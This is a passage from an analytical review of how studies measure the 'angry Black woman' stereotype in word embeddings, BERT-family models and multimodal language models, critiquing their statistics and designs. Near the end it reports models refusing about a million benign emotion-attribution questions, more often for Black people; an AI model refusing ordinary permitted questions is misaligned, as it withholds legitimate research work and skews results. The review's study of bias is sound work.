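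A racial gap that is larger among women than among men is a better sign of an interaction. With the name alone, averaged GloVe has nearly equal gaps, 1.19 among women and 1.06 among men. In both sizes of GPT-2, the gap is larger among men. Only BERT's results fit a penalty specific to Black women, with gaps of 1.13 (base) and 1.43 (large) among women and 0.37 among men in both sizes.

But the rarity of Black women's names, which Wolfe and Caliskan documented, could produce the same pattern in BERT. Telling the explanations apart would require repeating the comparison with names matched on frequency.

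The angry Black woman test may mostly detect a general association with unpleasant words. Its list of opposites already raised this suspicion, and the pleasantness tests support it. Tan and Celis ran both tests on Black and White women's names. With the name alone, the two tests' effect sizes correlate at 0.93 across the seven models, and at 0.78 without GPT, where both effect sizes are strongly negative. A fairer test of the stereotype would use equally unpleasant words in both lists, such as "angry" and "hostile" against "gloomy" and "timid".

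### Whether "woman" means a White woman

*Unequal Representations* (Lepori, 2020) tested Crenshaw's point that "women" tends to mean White women and "Black people" tends to mean Black men, rather than testing for stereotypes. It used representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience.

To find out whose names lie closer to the idea of a woman, he drew ten Black women's names, ten White women's names and ten words such as "woman" and "girl". He computed how different the vectors were for each of the 435 possible pairs among these 30 items. He then compared the differences with two idealised patterns. In one, the Black women's names form a single cluster with the female words and the White women's names stand apart. In the other, the White women's names are in the cluster. He repeated this for 100 random draws and recorded how well each pattern fitted, with 1 as a perfect fit:

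| Vectors | Concept | Fit with the concept next to Black women | Fit with the concept next to the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, names | Female | 0.091 | 0.669 (White women) |
| GloVe, names | Black | 0.174 | 0.298 (Black men) |
| BERT, labels in sentences | Female | 0.050 | 0.110 (White women) |
| BERT, labels in sentences | Black | 0.253 | 0.289 (Black men) |

All four comparisons come out in the direction expected from Crenshaw's argument. For BERT, Lepori used labels such as "Black woman" because the names had failed a basic check. BERT's vectors placed the female words nearer to Black men's names than to Black women's, an error that did not occur with White names. Lepori concluded that BERT's vectors for Black women's names contain too little information to test. This also undermines other association tests that use these names in BERT, including those by May and colleagues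 and by Tan and Celis.

The GloVe result for the female concept is large, but name frequency may explain part of it, since White women's names are closer in frequency to common words such as "woman" and "girl". For the Black concept in GloVe, Lepori mostly used the names of countries in Africa and the Caribbean. News articles may mention these countries mainly when covering politics and sport, where most of the people are men, and this could bring the countries' vectors closer to those of men's names.

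The BERT results avoid the problems with names, but the differences are small. They are all highly significant (p < 0.001), but because the 100 draws came from the same short lists of words, this shows only that the result is stable for those words and does not show whether it would hold for others.

Lepori's study supports the concern that tests using broad labels such as "Black people" or "women" may reveal little about Black women, though the study doesn't measure anger.

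### Doubts about the test itself

May and colleagues were among the first to doubt their own method, which assumes that a list of names or adjectives stands for one coherent idea, so replacing some words with similar ones shouldn't change the result much. They ran three tests of whether Black names lie closer to unpleasant words, and the tests differed only in their word lists. For ELMo, with the words placed in sentences, the p-values were 1, 0.97 and 0.0001. The smallest p-value came from the test with the shortest lists, which should have been the least likely to detect an effect. In BERT, men's words were significantly closer to mathematics than to the arts, but they were not significantly closer to science than to the arts.

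The test sentences may also have unintended meanings. "This is compromising", one of the sentences representing the opposite of the stereotype, sounds more like a description of something that could damage a reputation than of a flexible person.

Gao and Wan (2022), in *Social Biases in Automatic Evaluation Metrics for NLG*, found the same sensitivity to names and group terms when they applied the angry Black woman test to programs that grade machine-written text against a reference text. BERTScore had an effect size of 1.70 with names and −0.44 with group terms. Word Mover's Distance, which uses fixed word vectors, had the reverse pattern, with −0.31 for names and 1.45 for group terms. A researcher who used only one kind of cue would have reached opposite conclusions about the two programs.

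The tests' use of cosine similarity is another possible weakness. In language models such as BERT, word vectors tend to point in roughly the same direction, so even unrelated words have high cosines. *Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations* (2026) cites several studies that found this makes cosines an unreliable measure of meaning. Some researchers now begin by isolating the part of each vector that relates to the trait they are studying.

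May and colleagues stress that the test can detect bias but can't show its absence. A model might associate Black women with anger through words that aren't on the list, or in a way that cosine similarity doesn't capture. The low scores of BERT and GPT therefore don't show that these models were fairer than GloVe.

The test is also one-sided. Its p-value is the share of random divisions with an S at least as large as the real one, so a strong effect in the opposite direction gets a p-value close to 1. Tan and Celis note that none of their negative effects were significant, but a negative effect cannot be significant under this formula. Their effect of −0.92 for the medium GPT-2 might well have been significant in a two-sided test.

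### Whether vector tests predict what models do

A vector test is useful for judging a model only if it predicts the model's answers, which are what people mostly encounter. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) compared association tests with unfairness in finished applications, for several tasks and languages. It found positive correlations only in very restricted settings, and often found no correlation or a negative one. Later evidence is more mixed. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) notes that the early negative results came mainly from fixed word vectors, and that some later studies found stronger links when models work from prompts or write summaries.

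Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, compared a vector test with a prompt-only test. They asked GPT-4 to assign words such as "painful" and "joyful" to one of two groups, such as "Black" or "White", and then to make a related decision about two people. Across 617 decisions, bias in the word task predicted bias in the decision with a coefficient of 0.99, compared with 0.31 for the vector test. The word task improved the fit of the statistical model by 9.7 percent, while the vector test improved it by 1.5 percent.

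The comparison was somewhat biased against the vectors, because they came from a separate OpenAI model. Vectors from GPT-4 itself might have predicted its decisions better, but OpenAI doesn't release them. GPT-4 also did the word task and made the decision in the same conversation, so its first answer may have influenced its second.

This problem continues with newer models. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) ran the 2017 test on current vectors from the Gemma and Qwen3 model families. It found large gender associations in job advertisements, with effect sizes of 1.01 to 1.45. But the vectors again came from different models than the chatbots it studied, and the paper calls them indirect evidence about the chatbots' behaviour.

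Even a strong association that a model expresses when asked directly may have little effect on its decisions. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, gave eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, Chilean surnames that suggest an upper-class background. When asked to guess a person's school or university from the surname alone, seven of the eight models rated a prestigious one 7 to 62 percentage points more likely for these surnames than for common ones. When the same models judged matched applications for jobs, fellowships or legal aid, the surnames made almost no difference.

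Across the eight models, the strength of the association and its effect on decisions correlated at only 0.20 (p = 0.63). Eight models are too few for a precise estimate, and the decisions barely changed, so there was little effect to predict. The applications also contained evidence about each person. A question about how a stranger feels contains much less, so an association could affect the answer more.

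The most favourable recent evidence concerns changes within a model. In *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States*, Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained models further on harmless or harmful examples and tested whether the models' vectors could be used to identify which versions had become more biased. Vectors from before and after further training aren't directly comparable, because the training changes the whole vector space. They therefore described each sentence by its similarity to 1,000 fixed reference sentences and measured whether social groups had moved towards negative descriptions.

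This movement tracked the change in biased output in 15 of 18 settings. In one test with Llama, it ranked a version with increased bias above one without in 96 percent of pairs, compared with 78 percent for the ordinary sentence test and 50 percent for guessing. However, the researchers had deliberately created the bias with harmful training examples. The method compares related versions of a model, so it can't assess a single model by itself. It also doesn't identify which groups are affected, and its groups don't combine race and gender.

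*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) offers one reason why vector tests and behaviour often disagree. Its detectors found bias perfectly in artificial sentences built around the group marker, but did only somewhat better than guessing in realistic text, where the marker is a small part. "This is Latoya" is an extreme example of an artificial sentence, because it contains almost nothing but the name. In a long message that mentions Latoya once, her name has much less influence on the vector.

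None of these studies tested whether a vector association between Black women and anger predicts what a model says about Black women. The 2020 comparison recommends judging models by measuring bias directly in their applications. It describes association tests as good tools for studying bias in human writing, where the vectors summarize the text and don't need to predict a model's behavior.

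## Traits and emotions attached to each group in large text collections

Some researchers start from a long list of traits and work out which group each trait is closest to, instead of testing for one stereotype. If the angry Black woman stereotype is strong in ordinary writing, "angry" and "hostile" should be closer to Black women than to Black men or White women.

### Placing each trait by race and by gender

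Charlesworth, Ghate and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting intersectional stereotypes from embeddings*, introduced a method of this kind called Flexible Intersectional Stereotype Extraction. They applied it mainly to the GloVe vectors of web pages that May and colleagues had used. It has five steps:

1. Choose the traits and the words for each group. From about 400 adjectives, Charlesworth and colleagues kept the 50 most positive and the 50 most negative, including "kind", "angry" and "hostile". They used twelve words for each group.
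2. For each trait, compute the average cosine similarity with each group's words.
3. Subtract the Black average from the White one to get the trait's position on a race axis, and do the same with men and women for a gender axis.
4. Cross the two axes, so that every trait falls into one of four quadrants.
5. Count the traits in each quadrant and compare their qualities, such as how warm they are.

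In an invented example, "grumpy" has an average cosine similarity of 0.20 with the White words, 0.16 with the Black words, 0.22 with the words for men and 0.25 with the words for women. It is closer to the White words than to the Black words by 0.04, and closer to the words for women than to those for men by 0.03, so it counts as a trait of White women.

In the main set of vectors, 59 percent of the traits fell to White men and 5 percent to Black women. Other vectors gave quite different shares:

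| Vectors | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, web pages | 59% | 30% | 6% | 5% |
| GloVe, Wikipedia | 46% | 21% | 10% | 23% |
| fastText, Wikipedia | 40% | 24% | 15% | 21% |
| BERT, three versions | 26–35% | 45–61% | 2–9% | 6–19% |

In the Wikipedia vectors, Black women have about as many associated traits as White women and more than Black men. In all three BERT versions, White women have the most.

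### Checking the method against real occupations

Nobody knows the true answer for traits, so Charlesworth and colleagues first tested the method on 143 occupations, for which American labour statistics give the actual workforce:

| | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual workforce | 48% | 37% | 10% | 5% |
| GloVe, web pages | 59% | 20% | 12% | 9% |

They concluded that the two rows don't differ significantly (p = 0.06). However, their test statistic of 7.53 is what you get by treating the percentages as counts out of 100. With 143 occupations it would be about 10.8, which is significant (p ≈ 0.01). The largest error is in the share for White women, which is little more than half of what it should be.

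The method put 57 percent of the individual occupations in the right quadrant, which is somewhat better than guessing. With four quadrants of these sizes, shuffling the occupations at random would get about 37 percent right, and answering "White men" every time would get 48 percent. Charlesworth and colleagues describe the result as no better than chance, but their statistics show that they took chance to be 50 percent. The method was right for 69 percent of the occupations with a clear majority by race and gender.

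This check provides little evidence that the method works for Black women, because only about seven of the 143 occupations belonged in their quadrant. The method could get good results for other occupations, such as carpenters and nurses, and still be wrong about Black women.

### What a share of 5 percent means

According to Northwestern University's *Kellogg study suggests that some intersectional groups are more represented than others*, 59 percent of "traits in the English language" are associated with White men. The figure actually refers to 59 of 100 selected adjectives. Each adjective is assigned entirely to one quadrant, even if it is only very slightly closer to one group than to another.

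The share of traits was low for both Black women (5 of 100) and Black men (6 of 100). Only 11 traits fell on the Black side of the race axis, and 35 fell on the women's side of the gender axis. If the two axes were unrelated, about 4 traits would fall on both the Black side and the women's side, which is close to the actual 5.

The share also depends on where each axis has its zero point. One of the words for White people was "American", a very common word used in many contexts. If the White words as a whole lie slightly closer to adjectives than the Black words do, nearly every trait falls on the White side. To compare the traits' qualities, Charlesworth and colleagues recentred each axis on the average trait. They used the same vectors that produced the 5 percent, but their percentages after recentring imply 25 traits for Black women and 18 for White women.

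The figure also doesn't measure how often people write about Black women. The calculation with GloVe uses words for Black people and words for women, but no word or phrase for Black women. Wolfe and Caliskan's name counts are better evidence that Black women are scarce in text, because their names were rarer than those of the other three groups. Charlesworth told Northwestern University that AI would probably be particularly inaccurate for women of colour if they are invisible in its data. This is plausible, but the trait shares can't confirm it.

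Any estimate of Black women's emotions based on only five traits is very unstable. If one of the five were an anger word, anger would make up 20 percent of their profile, but if that word moved slightly across an axis, the figure would fall to zero. If the traits are treated as a random sample, which is a generous assumption, the 95 percent confidence interval for one in five runs from about 1 to 72 percent. For White men, 12 anger words out of 59 would also be about 20 percent, but the interval would run from about 11 to 33 percent.

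The recentred results are a little more useful, since they give each group at least 18 traits:

| Share of the group's traits | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 56% | 50% | 43% | 48% |
| Warm | 56% | 56% | 43% | 48% |
| High arousal | 53% | 39% | 48% | 56% |
| Dominant | 56% | 50% | 43% | 44% |

Arousal here means how much activity a word evokes, and anger is an unpleasant emotion with high arousal. Of the 25 traits associated with Black women, 14 are high in arousal. That is the largest share of any group and fits the stereotype of the angry Black woman, but the small share of dominant traits does not fit it. For White women, 7 of 18 traits are high in arousal, and chance could easily produce a difference of this size. The article plots "angry" and "hostile" with the other traits but doesn't discuss where they fall.

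### Why two axes can miss the combination

A trait's place in the Black women's quadrant shows that it leans towards Black people and towards women. It doesn't show that texts attach the trait to Black women in particular. Here is an invented collection of 1,000 mentions of people:

| | Mentions | Described as angry | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 600 | 72 | 12% |
| White women | 300 | 18 | 6% |
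| Black men | 70 | 7 | 10% |
| Black women | 30 | 6 | 20% |

The writers describe Black women as angry far more often than any other group. But the race axis combines men and women, and the gender axis combines Black and White people. The writers describe 13 percent of Black people as angry, compared with 10 percent of White people, so "angry" leans towards Black. They describe 12 percent of men as angry, compared with 7 percent of women, so it also leans towards men. The method would therefore call it a trait of Black men, even though the writers describe Black men as angry less often than White men. Black women raise the share for Black people above the share for White people, but there are too few of them to raise the share for women above the share for men.

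The opposite error is also possible, because a trait that leans slightly towards Black people and slightly towards women falls in the Black women's quadrant even if race and gender don't interact.

With BERT, Charlesworth and colleagues used sentences that name the whole combination, such as "That is a rich Black woman". This gives Black women the same weight as every other group, but the next step still hides the interaction between race and gender because it averages the differences. The race position of "angry", for example, is the average of the race gap among women and the race gap among men, whereas the interaction is the difference between those two gaps. In the invented example, if the shares were 4 percent for White women and 16 percent for Black women, with those for men unchanged, "angry" would still be assigned to Black men, even with equal weights.

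Charlesworth and colleagues acknowledge that crossing two separately built axes may be inappropriate if intersectionality isn't additive, but they reply that the GloVe and BERT results broadly agree. Both versions rely on separate axes, however, so their agreement can't show that the axes capture the combination. The results also don't agree very well for race and gender, since the largest share goes to White men in one version and to White women in the other.

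Lepori's results give another reason for doubt, since they suggest that general words for "Black" and "woman" poorly indicate what texts associate with Black women.

### Traits tied only to the combination

People have stereotypes about combinations of ethnicity and gender that they don't have about either alone. In 2013, the psychologists Negin Ghavami and Letitia Anne Peplau asked participants to list stereotypes of various groups. According to W. W. Norton's textbook chapter "Sexism and Stereotypes", participants described Middle Eastern women as quiet, but not Middle Eastern people in general. When asked about an ethnic group with no gender given, participants gave answers more like those for the group's men than those for its women.

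Guo and Caliskan (2020), in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, tried to find such traits automatically in GloVe vectors. They call a trait emergent if it belongs to the combination but to neither part. For each word, their method compares its closeness to Black women's names with its closeness to the names of each other group. A word that scores above a threshold in any of these comparisons counts as tied to Black women. The method then removes words that also lean towards Black people in general or towards women in general. (The formula in the paper's appendix takes a union where this description requires an intersection, so anyone reusing the method should check the code.)

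The method was tested against stereotypes that Ghavami and Peplau had collected, which were treated as the correct answers. Three of the 14 traits for Black women, "aggressive", "assertive" and "loud", are close to anger or dominance. "Aggressive" and "assertive" are emergent, but "loud" is not, because participants also applied it to Black people in general. For Black men, the closest traits are "violent", "dangerous" and "loud". The word "angry" was not in the test.

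These lists are identical to the human answers used as the test's answer key. They are not traits that an algorithm discovered in web text, although Guo and Caliskan present them among their findings. The evidence that GloVe contains the same traits is weak. The method correctly classified 84.7 percent of 98 words as emergent traits of Black women or not, which the paper compares with a random rate of 9.2 percent. But only nine of the words were emergent traits, so answering "no" every time would have scored 90.8 percent. Another 25 words were insects, such as "mosquito", which should be easy to reject. Guo and Caliskan also chose the threshold using the same 98 words, which tends to make accuracy higher than it would be on new words.

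Their paper contains a more informative result about general negativity. They took sentences containing each name or adjective from Reddit comments, computed the word's vector in its sentence, and pooled the effect sizes from many random draws. This avoids artificial sentences such as "This is Latoya". In the table, a positive number means that the first group's names lie closer to pleasant words:

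| Names compared | ELMo | BERT | GPT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women and Black men | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| White women and Black women | 0.09 | 0.50 | −0.15 | −0.20 |
| White men and Black men | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.04 | −0.34 |

In all four models, Black women's names are closer to pleasant words than Black men's are. In Tan and Celis's template tests, by contrast, Black women's names usually showed the largest gap from White men's. The race gaps don't follow a consistent pattern, and each group has only twelve names. Still, the results from real sentences don't support the idea that these models associate Black women with unpleasantness more than any other group.

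### Friendliness, dominance and threat

Some researchers have a model fill in a blank instead of using names or vectors. In *Intersectional Race-Gender Stereotypes in Natural Language*, Bao and Gries (2024) used twelve BERT-family models trained on various combinations of books, Wikipedia, news articles, pages linked from Reddit, and tweets. They gave the models pairs of sentences such as "Most ___ women are friendly" and "Most ___ women are unfriendly", and recorded how probable "Black" and "Asian" were in the blank.

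A raw probability mostly reflects how common a word is, so they used the logarithm of the ratio between the two sentences. If "Black" has a probability of 0.02 in the friendly sentence and 0.04 in the unfriendly one, the score is log(0.02/0.04), or −0.69. The word's overall frequency largely cancels out. Each quality had twelve pairs of opposites. The differences between the Black and Asian groups, in standard deviations, were:

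| Black compared with Asian | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly | −0.37 | −0.40 |
| Trustworthy | +0.05 (not significant) | +0.27 |
| Dominant or assertive | +0.23 | +0.25 |

The models associated Black women with less friendliness and more dominance than they did Asian women. But the gaps between Black and Asian men were almost the same, so the pattern isn't specific to Black women. Black women and Black men didn't differ significantly on any of these qualities.

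Bao and Gries included no White group, so Black women could score as less friendly simply because the models associate Asian women with unusual friendliness. They also didn't test anger. Their words for unfriendliness include "cold", "shy" and "unresponsive", which describe a withdrawn person better than an angry one.

Cao, Sotnikova and colleagues (2022), in *Theory-Grounded Measurement of U.S. Social Stereotypes in English Language Models*, compared models with people directly. They asked participants in the United States how American society views 25 groups on 16 scales, and kept the answers of the 133 who passed their quality checks. These are the White participants' average ratings on the most relevant scales:

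| Scale from 0 to 100 | Women | Men | White people | Black people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threatening to benevolent | 64 | 40 | 54 | 31 |
| Cold to warm | 54 | 42 | 57 | 53 |
| Dominated to dominant | 34 | 85 | 73 | 26 |

White participants thought society sees Black people as threatening, but not as particularly cold. They also rated Black people as dominated, perhaps because they took the question to be about power in society, not personality. Black participants put Black people near the middle of the threat scale, at 50, but very few of them rated each group.

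Nobody rated Black women or Black men. If the effects of race and gender on threat simply added up, Black women would score about 44, close to White men at about 42. But Cao and colleagues mention that Ghavami and Peplau's participants said Black women have "an attitude". That is probably the closest any of these human data come to the angry Black woman stereotype, and adding separate ratings would miss it. Guo and Caliskan's 98 words don't include "an attitude" either.

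For the models, Cao and colleagues developed a sensitivity test that measures how much a model's last layer would have to change before a given trait became its most likely answer. The idea is that a few new examples could easily change a prediction about a group that rarely appears in the training text, so the raw probability is a poor measure of how stable the association is. This makes the test attractive for studying Black women. With RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, the test correlated better with people's ratings than the other measures did, but the correlation was only 0.20.

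They then gave RoBERTa combinations of groups and looked for traits that scored higher for the combination than for either part. "Dominant" was one such trait for "female Black person", which seems to fit the Sapphire stereotype, but it was also one for "female Native American", "female Indian person" and "Latina". For "female Indian person", the opposite trait, "dominated", also scored higher. The results may therefore reflect the awkward wording or the topic of power rather than a stereotype about Black women.

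Across all combinations of race and gender, RoBERTa's traits resembled those for the gender alone (a correlation of 0.48) more than those for the race alone (0.37). The model could therefore easily miss a stereotype that depends on both race and gender. Cao and colleagues say that their traits are less specific than the angry Black woman stereotype, and they found that the model reproduced human stereotypes of combinations only somewhat better than chance.

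### The methods' answers compared

None of these studies reports a result for the word "angry", so the table gives the closest qualities:

| Study | Source of the result | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlesworth and colleagues | GloVe vectors, recentred | 48% of traits warm, 56% high arousal | 43% warm, 48% high arousal |
| Guo and Caliskan, trait lists | Human answers | Aggressive, assertive, loud | Violent, dangerous, loud |
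| Guo and Caliskan, names | Four language models, Reddit sentences | Closer to pleasant words than Black men | Closer to unpleasant words than Black women |
| Bao and Gries | Twelve BERT models | Less friendly and more dominant than Asian women | Less friendly and more dominant than Asian men |
| Cao and colleagues | RoBERTa | "Dominant", as for several other groups of women | No comparable result |

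In studies that compare Black women with Black men on warmth or pleasantness, Black women score about the same or higher. The evidence for a stereotype specific to Black women, involving aggression, assertiveness and attitude, comes mainly from people's answers.

### Counting emotion words directly

A simpler approach is to count how often anger words appear near mentions of Black women. Researchers often convert these counts to pointwise mutual information, which is the logarithm of the ratio between how often a word and a group appear together and how often they would if they were unrelated. If "angry" appears near mentions of Black women twice as often as expected, the score is log₂(2), or 1. This method doesn't use axes and can score each combination of race and gender separately.

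Recent studies that do this for emotions seem to be rare. The closest is *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025), which applied the measure to historical documents. "Brave" and "ingenious" were associated with White men, and "active" and "tall" with non-White men. "Pretty", "beautiful" and "murdered" were associated more with White women than with non-White women, while "elderly" was strongly associated with non-White women. These words relate more to looks and age than to emotion, and the category of non-White women includes more than Black women. But the results show that direct counts can detect differences among women that a single gender axis would average out.

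The scarcity of Black women in text also makes this method less reliable. Suppose "angry" appears near one in every 1,000 mentions of a person. In a collection with 300,000 mentions of White men, the expected count is about 300, and chance would rarely move it by more than 35. With 3,000 mentions of Black women, the expected count is 3, and chance alone could easily produce anything from 0 to 6. A single essay about the angry Black woman stereotype could double the count, so a researcher would need to count the phrase "angry Black woman" separately from other descriptions.

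## Asking language models what a person feels

Collections of text may contain too few mentions of Black women to measure much, but a researcher can ask a language model any number of questions about them. The researcher usually gives the model a short description of an event, names the group a person belongs to, and asks which one emotion that person would mainly feel. The researcher repeats this for many events and groups, then counts how often each group gets each emotion. Every group gets the same events, so a difference in the counts must come from the name or picture of the group, or from chance.

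The wording of a prompt determines whose emotion the answer describes. Some prompts are about another person, as in "What is the main emotion a Black woman would feel?" Persona prompts instruct the model to answer as that person. Other prompts instruct the model to read a story as a member of the group and name the emotion in it, so the answer describes how a reader from that group would interpret the story.

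### The first study, on gender alone

*Angry Men, Sad Women* introduced the procedure in 2024, using persona prompts for men and women. The events came from ISEAR, an international survey in which about 3,000 people described occasions when they had felt anger, disgust, fear, guilt, joy, sadness or shame. Five models, including GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 2, answered anger 13,173 times for men and 7,042 times for women, and sadness 6,886 times for men and 10,635 times for women. If each gender had half of the usable answers, anger made up about 12 percent of the answers for men and 7 percent for women.

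The survey also recorded what people had felt. The researchers limited one Llama 2 model to the seven emotions in the survey. When it answered as a man, it chose anger for 93 percent of the events that had made someone angry, but only about half of its anger answers were right. When it answered as a woman, it chose anger for 49 percent of those events, and 81 percent of its anger answers were right. In the paper's main example, a woman had reported feeling anger over a serious argument with a dear person. For this event, a Llama 2 model answered sadness for a woman and anger for a man.

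### Adding race and photographs

Kamruzzaman and colleagues extended the procedure to race in 2025. They used 2,100 events from the same survey, 300 for each emotion, and 400 photographs of neutral faces from the Chicago Face Database. The photographs showed 50 women and 50 men from each of four groups: Asian, Black, Latin and White. They tested four open models that accept both text and images: Gemma3-12B, Llama3.2-Vision-11B, LLaVA-13B and MiniCPM-V-8B. They indicated the person's race and gender in words ("a Black female"), with a photograph, or with both, and used three wordings for each kind of question.

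With words alone, the models answered "anger" 34,300 times for Black people and 24,600 times for Asian people. They also chose anger most often for Black people with photographs alone (29,800 times) and with both cues (27,000). The differences between races were largest with words and smallest with photographs. *Evaluating the Impact of Racial Cues on MLLMs Judgements* (Kamruzzaman and Kim, 2025) found a similar contrast when models rated how offensive or polite a remark was. Labels made the models much more likely to choose the harshest ratings for a Black speaker.

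One possible reason is that the models didn't always recognise the race of the person in a photograph. When Kamruzzaman and colleagues asked them directly, they named it correctly 77 percent of the time. The researchers conclude that the models can recognise race but largely don't use it to choose an emotion. But if the wrong answers were spread evenly across the other three groups, these errors alone would shrink every gap between races by about 30 percent.

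### How large the difference is

The design implies 2.52 million text questions per race: two genders, 50 repeats, 2,100 events, four models and three wordings. The count of 34,300 would then mean that the models answered anger for Black people only 1.4 percent of the time, compared with 1.0 percent for Asian people. Those rates are too low to be believable, because a seventh of the events came from people who had felt angry.

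The published counts may be averages. The appendix reports that Llama alone answered shame for Asian people about 70,000 times, yet the figure for all four models together is only 24,800. The possible rates are:

| If the counts are | Questions per race | Anger, Black people | Anger, Asian people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totals | 2,520,000 | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| Averages over the four models | 630,000 | 5.4% | 3.9% |
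| Averages over models and wordings | 210,000 | 16.3% | 11.7% |

The last row looks the most realistic, but the paper doesn't state the base, so the ratio is safer to use. If each race had about the same number of usable answers, the models chose anger about 39 percent more often for Black people than for Asian people.

The significance tests don't settle the question. For this comparison, the appendix gives a chi-squared statistic, which measures how much two counts differ relative to what chance would produce, of 11,205. The standard formula instead gives about 1,600 if the counts are totals, and about 6,700 or 22,300 if they are averages of the two kinds in the table. The six results for disgust are also identical to four decimal places for words and for photographs, probably because of a copying error. The directions of the differences are therefore more trustworthy than their sizes.

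### Black women and the other groups

The models attributed the most anger to Black men. Within every race, they attributed less anger and frustration to women than to men, and more fear. This ranking matches the prediction from research on faces, where people tend to see anger in both Black faces and male faces. It doesn't match the filmed-outburst experiment, in which viewers treated Black women differently from everyone else.

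Kamruzzaman and colleagues describe their analysis as intersectional because it compares all eight combinations of race and gender. They ran 224 tests on pairs of groups for the text questions, and 213 were significant, but they did not test for an interaction between race and gender. The paper shows the counts by race and gender only as bars in a chart, so a reader can't calculate the interaction for anger from the paper, though another researcher could do so using the public code and data.

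However, the appendix lists every pair of groups that did not differ significantly, and this list reveals some interactions that the researchers don't discuss.

In answers to text questions, frustration was attributed about equally to Black men and White men (chi-squared 2.0, p = 0.16), but clearly more to Black people overall than to White people (chi-squared 668). Almost all of the extra frustration must therefore have been attributed to Black women. This interaction between race and gender suggests the angry Black woman stereotype, if frustration counts as mild anger.

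Sadness shows another interaction between race and gender. With text questions, the models attributed more sadness to women than to men in every racial group except Black people. Black women and Black men differed significantly, so the models must have attributed less sadness to Black women than to Black men. Black men got about as much sadness as White women, so Black women must also have got less than White women. The models' association of women with sadness apparently did not extend to Black women, much as Crenshaw argued that beliefs about "women" often leave Black women out.

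Photographs produced the opposite pattern for anger. Black people were assigned more anger than Latin people overall, but Black women and Latin women did not differ significantly, so most of the extra anger must have been assigned to Black men. The data therefore probably contain several interactions, whose direction depends on the emotion and the cue. These interactions come from the same flawed tables, so they need checking against the raw answers.

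The models also differed in ways that the combined results don't show. With text questions, Gemma's most distinctive answers for Black people were betrayal and fear, and it gave each most often for Black women. Llama's most distinctive answers for Black people were frustration, fear and anger. A combined finding may therefore depend heavily on one or two models.

### Unique words and explanations

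Kamruzzaman and colleagues also looked for words that the models used for only one group. Their ten examples for Black women include "gloomy", "hopeless", "shamed" and "unmotivated", which suggest low spirits, but also "assured" and "reverence". None of the ten is a word for anger. The closest word in the women's lists, "irritable", appears in the list for White women. The examples for Black men include "threatened" and "protective".

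These lists are weak evidence. A word that appears for only one group among almost 29 million answers is probably very rare, and a single odd answer could put it on the list. Common words such as "anger" can't appear on any list, because the models used them for every group. The lists therefore can't show that the models attributed gloom to Black women more often than anger.

In a separate test, the researchers asked the models to explain their answers. When the event was finding out that a close acquaintance had misunderstood the person for two years, LLaVA assigned anger to a Black man and explained that he had to deal with injustice and small slights every day. Gemma gave almost the same explanation in a response that assigned shame to an Asian man. The explanation evidently doesn't determine the emotion, and it may be a justification added after the model has selected one.

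The explanations could still help researchers study the modern Sapphire stereotype, which treats anger as part of a woman's character. Blaming discrimination treats the anger as a response to circumstances, but also assumes that every Black person experiences an acquaintance's mistake in terms of race. Researchers could sort the explanations by whether they attribute the anger to the person or the situation, as the viewers of the filmed outburst did.

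### Asking the same question 50 times

Kamruzzaman and colleagues put every text question to the models 50 times to match the 50 photographs for each group. These repeats only measure how much a model's answer varies from one attempt to the next, whereas the photographs show 50 different people.

The usual chi-squared test assumes that every answer is independent. If a model gives the same answer all 50 times, the test statistic is 50 times too large. Dividing the published statistics by 50 is a harsh correction, but all six comparisons of anger between races remain significant with text questions. The smallest statistic, for Asian and White people, falls from 411 to 8.2, still above the usual threshold of 3.84. A small difference in shame between Black and White people is no longer significant, as its statistic falls from 8.0 to 0.2.

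The same events also recur across models and wordings, so the true uncertainty is even larger. Comparing the answers event by event would solve much of this problem, and *Angry Men, Sad Women* includes such a comparison. When the answer for a man was anger, the answer for a woman in the same event was also anger 53 percent of the time. Otherwise, it was often sadness, fear, hurt or betrayal.

Photographs have a similar problem because each face appears with all 2,100 events. A slightly tense jaw in one picture could therefore affect thousands of answers. Any conclusion about Black women's faces in general is based on a sample of 50 women, however many answers the models give.

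### Only one emotion per answer

The models had to give a single emotion, so an answer of betrayal for a Black woman doesn't mean that they associate less anger with her than with a Black man. Kamruzzaman and colleagues acknowledge that a single answer simplifies emotions, but say they wanted clear categories to compare. They also discarded any answer longer than one word.

*Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (Herbert, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, including GPT-5 mini, on 1,000 descriptions of people in photographs, changing only the person's gender. The models could choose several emotions from a list of 26. None of them assigned anger significantly more often to one gender (p-values from 0.38 to 0.97). Across all the emotions, only 4 of 155 tests were significant at the 0.05 level, fewer than the roughly 8 expected by chance.

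This result can be consistent with the earlier finding that models attach anger to men, since a model could include anger for both genders and still rank it first more often for men. The descriptions also included the person's location and activity, which left the models less to infer from stereotypes. The tests compared total counts, so they may have missed small shifts that comparing each description with its other-gender counterpart would detect. Herbert and colleagues did not vary race, so nobody knows whether allowing several answers would also remove the race gap.

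### When the models refuse

The models sometimes refused to say what a person would feel, which can distort the counts, especially if they refuse mainly when the event involves an insult or violence. Kamruzzaman and colleagues report 1,040,321 refusals among 30.24 million questions. With photographs alone, the models refused 7.9 percent of questions about Black people and 3.0 percent of those about White people. With text alone, the rates were 3.3 and 1.3 percent. Llama accounted for 70 percent of all refusals.

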